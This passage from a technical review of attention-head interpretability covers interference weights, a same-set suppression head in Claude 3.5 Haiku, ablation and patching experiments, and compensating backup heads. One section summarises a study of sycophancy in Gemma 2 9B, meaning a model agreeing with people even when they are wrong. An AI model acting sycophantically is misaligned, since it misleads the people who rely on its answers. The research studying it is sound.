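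Some similarity would appear by chance, because the projection maps millions of features to short vectors. If keys have 64 entries and 10 million features project to random directions, the closest match to any given feature will have a similarity of about 0.6. The real evidence is that the closest matches share a theme, which chance would not produce. But "relevant content" is a very broad theme, and people find themes easily, as the annotators did when they saw patterns in lists of sentences from random directions in BERT.

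Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they say they "aren't fully convinced". They examined only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description precise enough to test. With one, a researcher or another language model could check thousands of passages and flag those that don't fit. "Attends to relevant content" would fit almost any sensible attention pattern, so examples that match it are weak evidence that the head is monosemantic. The November study makes the task harder, because a complete description of an answer selection head would also have to cover when the head avoids harmful phrases.

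### Large weights that do nothing

The comparison also assumes that virtual weights reflect the head's function, but some large virtual weights don't. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the next-token prediction favored "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changed a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

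They call this an interference weight, a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that when features are in superposition, the connections between them overlap too. In the earlier example of three properties stored in two neurons, a connection meant for one property unavoidably gives the other two a weight of −0.5, which is of no use to the model.

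Olah and his co-authors trained two copies of a small model from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing copies can therefore distinguish the two kinds of weights in a toy model, but it is impractical for a model the size of Claude, which would have to be trained again from scratch.

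Turner and colleagues used two measurements on their single trained model. A weight's effectiveness is how much removing it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much removing it worsens them. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the model nearly always outweighed its effect. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, while removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. A connection's effect on real text is therefore a much better guide to its importance than its size alone.

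This complicates the argument about the answer selection head. Its projection implies that the query for a multiple-choice answer would match the key for relevant sentiment, but those two features never occur together. By Turner and colleagues' definition, that connection is interference, since it has no effect on any text the model reads. Training therefore creates no pressure to remove it. A head could even use the same key direction for two unrelated behaviors without hurting performance, as long as they never appear in the same passage. Either a single general behavior or a space-saving arrangement of separate behaviors would produce shared geometry.

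A useful test of the connection between the two features would use text in which both occur naturally, such as a quiz about the sentiment of movie reviews. If cutting the connection made the model's predictions worse there, the connection would be helping the model. Adding the sentiment feature to a quiz by hand would not show this, because the virtual weight already determines the score, so the head would attend to the feature whether or not the connection helps.

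Other methods try to separate useful connections from the rest during the analysis. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains one dictionary for a layer's queries and another for its keys, then learns a mask that removes feature pairs that aren't needed to reproduce the attention pattern. Because the target is the pattern and not the score, the mask should also discard terms that add the same amount to every key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) doesn't use a sparse dictionary. It compares queries and keys across cases that differ in only one feature to find the directions the head uses to match that feature. The method recovered the right directions in small attention heads trained on a task with known features, but a researcher must first choose which feature to vary.

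## Testing with controlled sentences: attention to the city that does not belong

The last of the four heads in the HeadVis paper is in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Luger and colleagues say they understand it only partially. They learned little from ordinary passages, so they wrote sentences in which one item didn't fit and looked at where the head attended. The rule they found holds almost perfectly on these sentences but explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text.

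### From place names to a guess

The first clue was that the top query and key tokens were both mostly places, with some names of people and teams. The passages showed attention between places and people, but two connections were puzzling. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In another, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". The basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his years with the Nets, so a head that linked players to their teams should have attended to "Kidd" from "Nets", not from "Knicks".

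Perhaps the head attends to things that don't belong with the query. Kidd is weak evidence for this, since he also played a season for the Knicks, so the researchers wrote clearer test cases. The head attended from "Madrid" to the soccer player Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. The head gives a lower attention score to a query and key that belong together, such as a country and one of its own cities. Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small is a different effect, in which a head lowers the probability of a word in the output.

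### The 185 sentences

For a systematic test, the researchers generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in a certain country. Four of the cities are in that country and one is foreign. An example would be "Lyon, Nice, Lille, Toulouse and Osaka are all cities in France." In 98 percent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

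That is 181 or 182 sentences out of 185. A head that attended to one of the five cities at random would get 20 percent on average, or 37 sentences, so luck can't explain the result, but the foreign city's position in the list might. If it always came last, a head that attended to the nearest city would score 100 percent. Luger and colleagues do not say whether they varied the position.

The head might also respond to whichever city differs from its neighbors, regardless of the country at the end. Two changes to the example would separate these possibilities. The table shows which city the head should attend to most from the country token:

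| What the head does | Original sentence | Osaka moved to the front | "France" changed to "Japan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the country's own cities | Osaka | Osaka | A French city |
| Attends to the city unlike the others | Osaka | Osaka | Osaka |
| Attends to the last city | Osaka | Toulouse | Osaka |

The paper reports neither change for these sentences. The 98 percent figure also reflects only which city got the most attention, not by how much. A sentence counts as a success even if the foreign city gets a weight of 0.02, the other cities get 0.01 each, and the start marker gets nearly all the rest.

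### A country and its cities point in opposite directions

Better evidence that the country matters comes from the head's own vectors, which Luger and his co-authors measured without using lists at all. They recorded the head's query on "The country France", for example, and its key on "The city Paris is well known", and did the same for many other countries and cities. From each query they subtracted the average over all countries, and from each key the average over all cities. Then they compared the directions using cosine similarity:

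| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

A country and its cities start out slightly alike, and the head's query and key matrices make them strongly opposed. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let the residual stream have four entries:

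| | French | Japanese | Is a country | Is a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Paris** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Osaka** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The cosine similarity of France and Paris is 1/5, because they share one entry and differ in two larger ones. France and Osaka share no entries, so their similarity is 0. Suppose $W_Q$ keeps only the first two entries, and $W_K$ keeps the same two but reverses their signs. The query for France is then (1, 0), the key for Paris is (−1, 0) and the key for Osaka is (0, −1). The similarity between France and Paris is now −1, while that between France and Osaka is still 0. The similarity between France and Paris is negative because $W_K$ reverses the signs, and larger in magnitude because the matrices drop the entries in which a country and a city differ.

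France isn't attracted to Osaka in this example. The head attends there because the softmax has to put the weight somewhere. If each of the four French cities has a score of −3 and Osaka has a score of 0, and nothing else competes, then Osaka gets

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + 4e^{-3}} \approx 0.83$$

and each French city gets about 0.04. In a real sentence, commas and the start marker compete too. Something must make the head prefer cities to commas, and the cosine similarities can't show what it is. To see why, write the query as an average plus a deviation, $\bar q + \tilde q$, and the key as $\bar k + \tilde k$. Apart from the usual scaling, the score is

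$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \tilde q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \tilde k + \tilde q \cdot \tilde k$$

For a given country token, the first two terms are the same whichever city it attends to, so they could raise attention to cities in general. The third term raises attention to some cities from every country token. The researchers' similarities describe only the last term, the match between a particular country and a particular city. If the third term is large for a famous city, the head could attend to that city even from its own country's token, which might explain the three or four sentences that did not fit the rule.

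Subtracting the averages also makes the +0.01 less informative than it looks. The deviations of all the cities add up to zero, so a country's dot products with them must too. If the dot products with its own cities are strongly negative, the rest have to be slightly positive on average. The informative results are the −0.47 and the individual values for other countries' cities, which are also near zero even though the subtraction doesn't guarantee that.

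Kamath and colleagues had already found heads with a similar preference in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it whether the color of a banana is yellow and, in a separate prompt, whether it is red. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched. Others, which they call discordance heads, did so when the color and the fruit didn't match. The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums, such as 18+5=23 and 18+6=23.

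The two types differ in the eigenvalues of the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and both positions contain $v$, their match contributes

$$v^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

to the score. A positive eigenvalue means that sharing the property raises the score, and a negative one means that sharing it lowers the score. In the invented example, the eigenvalue is −1 for both "French" and "Japanese". Kamath and his co-authors found that the eigenvalues were mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. Luger and colleagues do not give the eigenvalues of the same-set suppression head or say whether it is one of the discordance heads. The calculation needs only the weights, and it would show whether the sign flip is specific to places or applies to most of what the head compares.

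### The Ivory Coast passage

After finding this rule, the researchers returned to the connection from "Ivory" to "a". The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast is the only other country it mentions. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution to the attention score came from a feature for Ivory Coast at the query and a feature for Zambia at "a". So the head was again attending between two things from different sets, although this isn't apparent from the word "a" alone.

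Here the item that doesn't fit is the query, whereas in the 185 sentences it was the key. Luger and colleagues regard the typed sentences as one case of a broader behavior. The description "attends to the item that does not belong" is therefore too narrow, and "attends between places that do not belong together" covers both cases.

They tested this by replacing Ivory Coast with other places and measuring the attention to "a". The last column converts each weight $A$ into $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, which equals the score of "a" minus the combined score of all the other positions:

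| Place at the query | Attention to "a" | Lead over all other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | −2.44 |

Zambia and Lusaka get much less attention than most other countries, as same-set suppression predicts. But same-set suppression also predicts that Kenya or Ghana should behave like Ivory Coast, because none of them is Zambia. Instead, a typical other country is far below Ivory Coast. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia lowers the lead by 4.34, while replacing it with a typical unrelated country lowers it by 2.90, about two thirds as much. Same-set suppression can explain the remaining 1.45, so it is a real but smaller part of this example.

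Some of the gap may arise because the researchers noticed this connection for its strength, and almost any change to an unusually strong case is likely to weaken it. The query token may matter too. At "Ivory" the model has not yet read "Coast", so its query comes from half a name and the preceding text, while a name such as "Kenya" is already complete. Countries near Zambia may also share features with it and be partly suppressed. Sorting the 51 countries by distance from Zambia would be an easy check.

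The attribution also seems to conflict with the geometry, where a country and a foreign city were close to neutral. Here, the Ivory Coast feature and the Zambia feature raised the score. This may be because attributions do not subtract any averages, so they include any general tendency of the head to attend from one place to another. If so, the head attends from places to other places except when they belong together. Alternatively, there may be a specific attraction between these two features, which would help explain why Ivory Coast stands out from the other countries.

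### How a Zambia feature reached the word "a"

The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so something earlier in the model must have put the feature there. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues ranked all heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and examined what the leading candidate writes. This gave them a chain of three steps:

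1. An earlier head attends from "a" back to "chikumbuso".
2. Its OV circuit writes features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a".
3. The same-set suppression head reads those features in its key at "a", and attends there from "Ivory".

This is K-composition, as in induction, and it explains part of why the head's passages are so hard to read.

The chain doesn't fully explain the attention. The token "a" got 87 percent of it, leaving at most 13 percent for "chikumbuso", which is itself related to Zambia. Attributing a single score doesn't show why an ordinary article got so much more of it. The researchers also don't report replacing "chikumbuso" with the name of a nonprofit from another country. If the account is right, that change should remove the Zambia feature from "a" and, with Zambia as the query, undo the suppression.

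One passage also can't show whether the two heads usually work together. Elhage and colleagues measured this from the weights alone. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, their score for K-composition is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys read many of the directions that the earlier head writes. They then subtracted the score that random matrices of the same size would get. A high result for the two heads in Claude would suggest a regular partnership. A low one would be harder to interpret, since the heads might share only a few directions, including those for countries.

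### Typed sentences and ordinary text

Luger and colleagues looked through the head's passages again, now knowing what to look for, but many still did not fit the pattern. Some weren't about places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and in many it was hard to tell. But with the line width head, the three behaviors were recognizable in example after example. The researchers conclude that they have isolated part of what this head does with places, and that it isn't cleanly separable from the rest.

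This is consistent with the 98 percent, because the two results concern different conditional probabilities. The typed sentences measure how often the head attends as expected when the pattern is present, while the passages show how often the pattern is present when the head is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studies the same distinction for dictionary features. It uses a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checks whether the feature responds. Of 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, even though their examples looked clear. The same-set suppression head is the opposite case, because its examples are unclear but it is reliable on the typed sentences.

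Even the reliability holds only for one kind of sentence. Every test sentence in the set of 185 has the same wording, concerns cities and countries, and puts the country last. A study of other heads shows how much these choices can matter. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, examined heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that attend to the item in a list that meets a condition, such as being a fruit. They copied the heads' queries from one prompt into another with a different list and a different condition, and counted how often the model then chose the item that met the first prompt's condition:

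| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Landmark's country | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The researchers had found these heads using only types of object. When they tested other groupings, they found that the mechanism carries over to professions but fails for rhymes. They also moved the matching item to different places in the list, so a preference for one position could not produce the result.

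Word order mattered even more. In Gemma 27B, the success rate fell from 82 percent to 6 percent when the question came before the list in both prompts. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that when the question comes first, the model can mark matching items as it processes them, and then needs these heads much less. In Claude's case, if the sentence began with "France", each city would be a query and the country a key. The vectors Luger and his co-authors compared don't cover this arrangement, because the queries came from countries and the keys from cities.

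Other work gives reasons both to distrust chosen prompts and to use them. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found that strong evidence about a head on one set of prompts did not guarantee that its computation would carry over to others. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that which heads were active in GPT-2 Small depended heavily on the prompt's subject, although one of its datasets was too small for firm conclusions. In support of chosen prompts, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used artificial text to identify four induction heads in the open model OLMoE, then removed them while the model processed ordinary web text. At positions where induction should help, this affected the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

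Induction carried over in that case, but it is a much more precise rule than same-set suppression. Same-set suppression does not yet specify what counts as a set or where the head attends when a passage mentions no places. The year sweep exposed a similar gap in the rule for the line width head.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) offers a stricter standard. It describes each head with a short program that predicts an attention pattern, and scores the program by how well its prediction overlaps with the real pattern. A program for same-set suppression would need a list of places and what belongs to each, and would probably score very well on the 185 sentences. Its score on ordinary passages would measure how much of the head's attention the rule explains. The program would probably miss the connection from "Ivory" to "a" unless it could also read the features that earlier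 heads had written there.

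## Intervening on heads: does attention change the model's output?

In the HeadVis case studies, Luger and colleagues observe heads and change the input text, but they don't report removing or steering any of the four heads. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia, for example, changed where a head attended but didn't show that the model's predictions depend on that attention. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model while keeping the text the same. Kamath and his co-authors did this with the "correct answer" feature in their multiple-choice test.

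### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a head's output at some position, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts. If the prediction gets worse, the model was using that output. A picture of the head's attention can't show this.

Patching replaces $h$ with the value it had when the model read a different text. How the answer changes can reveal what information the head was carrying. Steering strengthens or weakens a signal, such as the head's whole output or one feature it reads, by a chosen amount. This shows whether that change is enough to alter the model's behavior.

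Researchers can also patch a head's queries, keys and values separately. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, did this in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, and each panel had a letter inside a shape. Suppose the model has to name the letter in the star. The researchers copy activations from a second run, which has a different image and asks about the heart. They chose the images so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter:

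| What the patch carries over | Letter the model gives |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The one in the first image's star |
| The request for a heart | The one in the first image's heart |
| The second image's layout | The one in the first image, where the second has its star |
| The location already chosen | The one in the first image, where the second has its heart |
| The finished answer | The one in the second image's heart |

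Patching the queries of eight heads at the word naming the shape carried over the request in 81.0 percent of cases. Patching the image keys that eight heads read carried over the layout in 83.1 percent, and patching both queries and keys carried over the chosen location in 95.0 percent. So the queries held which shape to look for and the keys where each shape was. An attention map would have shown only that "star" attends to the panel with the star.

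### Changing what Claude's heads match

Kamath and colleagues tested their account of induction on the prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". They selected the heads that carried "Sally" forward, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the first "Sally", they scaled down the features for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in the keys of those heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic names for an aunt. This is good evidence that the match causes the answer, because the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

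The method also worked on a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model normally answers with "grand". When the researchers weakened features for "opposite" on the query side, the model predicted "petit" and words with similar meanings, such as "faible" (weak). Weakening features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

In the experiment on the color of a banana, the model answers "Yes" when given the prompt with "yellow". The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of both the concordance heads, which respond to a match, and the discordance heads, which respond to a mismatch. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No", even though the prompt still contained "yellow".

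They could also flip the answer by scaling the output of a single head of either type, and scaling several had a stronger effect. One head's output can therefore be enough when amplified, but this doesn't show that one head decides the answer under normal conditions. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took more scaling than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and his co-authors suggest this is because a correct statement has to pass several checks, while one failure is enough to reject it. The two types of head might also need different amounts of scaling simply because their normal outputs differ in size.

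Researchers could run a similar experiment on the same-set suppression head. They could replace a French feature in the head's query with a Japanese one, then check whether the model still identifies Osaka as the city that isn't in France.

### Why one head is rarely enough

Kamath and his co-authors suspect that they had to steer so many heads in the "Aunt Sally" prompt because other heads compensate. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. This supports their explanation, since a head with a frozen pattern can't start attending somewhere new.

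An important head can look almost useless when other heads compensate for its removal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in GPT-2 Small on the grammar task in which the model should name John and not Mary. Normally, John's score is 2.57 higher than Mary's. Removing the three main heads that copy the correct name changes this margin by only 0.28, or about 11 percent, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the individual effects of all these heads.

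To find backups, Gong and his co-authors compare a head's importance before and after removing a chosen set of other heads:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect of removing the head after the set} - \text{effect of removing it alone}$$

A head's growth is how much the effect of removing it increases once the main heads are gone. If the effect is 0.02 in the intact model and 0.30 without the main heads, the growth is 0.28. In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a known backup head above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 percent when other sets of three heads were removed instead, even though this did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular rather than to damage in general.

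Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one were already opposing it, rather than lying dormant as backups. Copy suppression shows how this could work. If the heads that copy "John" are removed, the model predicts "John" less strongly, so a copy-suppression head suppresses it less. This restores part of the lost probability without any component changing its function.

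A single removal can't distinguish these explanations, so Ahmad and his co-authors varied the strength of a signal gradually. They gave four models true and false statements and changed the output of one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. On their scale, a strength $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They modeled the contribution of each later component as a straight line:

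$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal. If it is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes −2 normally and 0 when the signal is gone. Its contribution rises by 2 points only because it has stopped opposing the signal, though this can look like help. A dormant backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2 Small's grammar task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

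That leaves three heads unexplained, so Ahmad and colleagues' claim to have found the single explanation for compensation seems too strong. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates two sources of compensation in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. After ten heads were removed, compensation restored 0.97 points of the correct answer's lead. Weaker copy suppression accounted for some of this, but 0.51 points came from the other remaining components. Under either explanation, the damage from removing a head can be much smaller than the head's normal contribution.

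### A large change in attention with little effect

A head's attention can also change dramatically with little effect on the output. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, 948 situations with social pressure to agree. In each, the model played a neutral character and three agreeable ones, motivated respectively by warmth, a desire for approval and fear of conflict. Of the 96 heads they examined, head 12 in layer 26 showed the largest shift in attention between the neutral character and the agreeable ones, but they report that removing it barely changed the model's output.

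Jain and his co-authors cite a test in which removing ten leading heads together had only 1.6 to 4.4 percent of the effect of removing a whole layer's output, depending on the character. They conclude that the shift in attention results from information already in the residual stream and does not cause the behavior. This is plausible, but later heads could also compensate for the removed heads and hide their role. Repeating the removal with later heads frozen would help rule that out.

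Jain and colleagues report compensation, but their evidence is questionable. Removing six important heads together did only about a fifth as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which they take to mean that the heads compensate for each other. But if the heads were backups for each other, removing them together should do more damage than the sum, as in GPT-2 Small, where removing one such head does little and removing all of them does a lot. Less damage than the sum suggests instead that the effects of the removals partly cancel out, or that the heads are steps in the same chain, which breaks if any one of them is missing.

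They also found the opposite pattern in head 7 of layer 30. It didn't stand out on any of their six measures of attention and output size, but removing it disrupted the warm character 2.34 times as much as the other two.

### Small sets of heads that steer the output

*Head Pursuit* selects heads by what they write, without considering where they attend. For a topic such as countries, it ranks heads by how well a list of country names accounts for their outputs. It then multiplies each top head's output $h$ by a number $\alpha$. With $\alpha = -1$, $h$ becomes $-h$, a change twice as large as removing the head.

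In Mistral 7B, reversing eight heads (0.8 percent of the total) noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. The same method reduced toxic text when applied to heads that write offensive words. The table compares the number of toxic responses after reversing 32 heads with the number before:

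| Prompts | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the web | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Prompts written to provoke toxic answers | 0.49 | 0.95 |

In an image-captioning model, reversing the outputs of 16 heads removed almost all color words from the captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 such heads by 5 increased color words by more than 60 percent. These experiments show that the heads' outputs affect the captions, but they provide little evidence about attention because they change only the selected heads' outputs.

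Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tested attention directly. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They gave every head a score:

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

Here $A_{kk}$ is the total weight the head gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that always looks at panel 1 gets at most 1/6, while one that puts all its weight on the right panel each time gets 1. The researchers took the 100 highest-scoring heads of 1,152 and forced all their attention to the image onto one panel. They then asked about the strip as a whole and had another AI model judge which panel the answer described:

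| Heads redirected | Answers about the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 36% |
| Top 100 | 83.1% |
| Low-scoring heads chosen at random | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 | 0.9% |

Redirecting all the heads did worse than chance (16.7 percent) because the model no longer produced coherent text. When Gandikota and Bau changed the target panel every 50 tokens, the model's description switched to each new target, although the model kept numbering the panels in the usual order.

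Redirection worked 60 to 70 percent of the time in three other model families, but at most 39 percent in two models from the LLaVA family and 8.3 percent in a model called Bunny. Gandikota and Bau suspect that such heads form only if the part of the model that processes images keeps training along with the language model.

Researchers in both the sycophancy study and the comic-strip study looked for heads whose attention changed, but only those in the comic-strip study found heads that controlled the output. The gaze score is stricter, because attention has to move to the place the question is about. Gandikota and Bau also redirected many heads at once, which leaves fewer to compensate. However, Gandikota and colleagues found in later work on shapes and letters that heads selected by their effect on the answer read the chosen location better than heads selected by attention.

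### The dispute over attention as explanation

These results bear on a 2019 debate that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews. Many researchers had treated attention weights as explanations, assuming that a model relies on the words it attends to most. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended words often made little difference to the prediction.

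Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model may still be using its own attention pattern even if another pattern would give the same result. They also distinguished between a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer; an attention pattern can be either without being the other.

The newer experiments support both sides. Head 12 in layer 26 of Gemma is the kind of case the critics warned about, while the gaze heads show that attention can determine what a model describes. The dispute is hard to settle for attention in general, so researchers have to test the specific heads and behavior they want to explain.

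### Side effects of an intervention

Removing a polysemantic head, such as the line width head, disturbs all its behaviors at once. Measuring the damage separately for years, long words and line breaks would help, but changing only one behavior would be better. The "Aunt Sally" experiment came close to this by changing one kind of feature in the keys. *Head Pursuit* reverses a head's output at every position, which may partly explain why performance also declined on questions not about countries.

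Strong interventions can also push the model outside its normal range. Setting an activation to zero sounds neutral, but Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows why it may not be. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one. The midpoint, 5, carries no information about which is which, and each unit away from it changes $\lambda$ by 1. Setting the neuron to zero therefore gives

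$$\lambda = 0 - 5 = -5$$

This is five times as strong as the normal signal for "false". The researchers found that their linear relationship held between −1 and 1 but not below −1, so a model's response to such a value may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Replacing a head's output with its average is usually milder, but if the head has several behaviors, the average may be a mixture it never produces on real text. Patching avoids this problem by using a value from a real run of the model, although that value may still conflict with the rest of the text the model is processing.

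## Breaking attention layers into simpler units

Removing a head with three behaviors disturbs all three, so researchers would like a smaller unit. Luger and colleagues hope to find one, which they call an attentional feature. Each feature would have a single behavior and be active on only a few tokens, and many of them together would reproduce what an attention layer does. Nobody knows yet how to find these features. For now, Luger and colleagues study heads as a stand-in and use HeadVis to collect examples that any future method will have to handle.

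The plan is modeled on the transcoder, which similarly breaks MLP layers into simpler units. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP layer, turns it into a sparse list of feature activations, and uses these to predict the vector that comes out. The list is much longer than the vector. For example, the transcoders for Qwen 3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. A trained transcoder can replace the layer, so researchers can trace a computation through features instead of neurons.

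A transcoder has the same design as an MLP layer, only wider, which gives some hope that it computes its output the same way as the layer it replaces, though Luger and colleagues say this assumption sometimes fails. For the same reason, they expect an attentional feature to look roughly like an attention head, perhaps with a different number of dimensions or a modified softmax. A replacement with a completely different design might match the layer's outputs but misrepresent how the layer produces them.

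If the plan worked, they suspect the line width head would become three features and the answer selection head would remain a single feature with a high rank. Either head might also share its features with other heads.

### Polysemantic without superposition

Suppose a neuron is active for both years and long words. Its output is one number times a fixed vector, so it might add (5, 0) to the residual stream in both cases. A later layer that reads only this output can't distinguish years from long words. If a second neuron adds (0, 5) for years only, years produce (5, 5) and long words produce (5, 0). The meaning is now in the combination of the two neurons, which is superposition by definition.

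A head can write along many directions. For example, it might add the vector (5, 0) for years and (0, 5) for long words. A later layer can then read the first entry to detect years and the second to detect long words, without using any other head's output. This head is polysemantic because it has two unrelated behaviors, but they are not in superposition.

The separation fails if the head has more behaviors than directions. If the head can write to only two entries, a third behavior might have to use (5, 5), which looks the same as the first two happening together. A real head usually has at least 64 directions, enough for three behaviors to each have their own. The line width head's behaviors could still be in superposition if other heads contribute to them.

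A method for finding attentional features has to handle both cases. If the behaviors are all in one head, splitting that head is enough, but if each behavior is spread over several heads, the method must also combine its parts from those heads.

### Units that are hard to describe

Even the right unit may be hard to interpret. A transcoder feature has rank one, so a researcher can describe it by saying what it reads and writes. Few researchers have experience explaining objects with a rank as high as an attention head's.

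It would be convenient to break every head into heads of rank one, each comparing one property and writing in one direction. Luger and colleagues suspect that this can't reproduce every real head. A small invented example shows one reason. A head looks for a position that matches the query on two properties, and each match adds 3 to the score. Compare it with two rank-one heads that check one property each:

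| Position | Score in the original head | Weight in the original head | Average weight in the two rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both | 6 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Matches the first only | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Matches the second only | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Matches neither | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The original head adds the two match scores before the softmax, so the position that meets both conditions easily gets the most attention. Each rank-one head has its own softmax and gives the right position the same score as the one that meets only that head's condition. Raising the scores doesn't help, because neither head can give the right position more than half its attention.

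Researchers will therefore probably need units with a rank above one. Luger and colleagues say the problem is manageable if most attentional features have a rank between 2 and 6, because earlier work has interpreted features of about that size. Some features may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

Two methods from February 2026 measure how many dimensions a head uses for a given purpose. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* estimates the rank and directions of a chosen feature. It found interpretable low-rank parts in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including one that represents the category of an item in a list. But the method could miss what the head does in its other dimensions.

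*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) starts from the weights instead. A head's scores stay the same if its queries and keys rotate together, so the individual entries of a query have no meaning of their own. The singular value decomposition provides a natural set of directions:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term compares one direction at the query with one at the key, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. In a toy model, a few terms accounted for the attention only when the tokens contained a pair of features that the head was supposed to match. In Pythia, a family of small open models, attention generally became concentrated in fewer terms during training. That is encouraging, but the Pythia heads came from a circuit for a single grammar task, so the result is weak evidence of how many terms heads need on ordinary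 text.

### Methods that keep the original attention patterns

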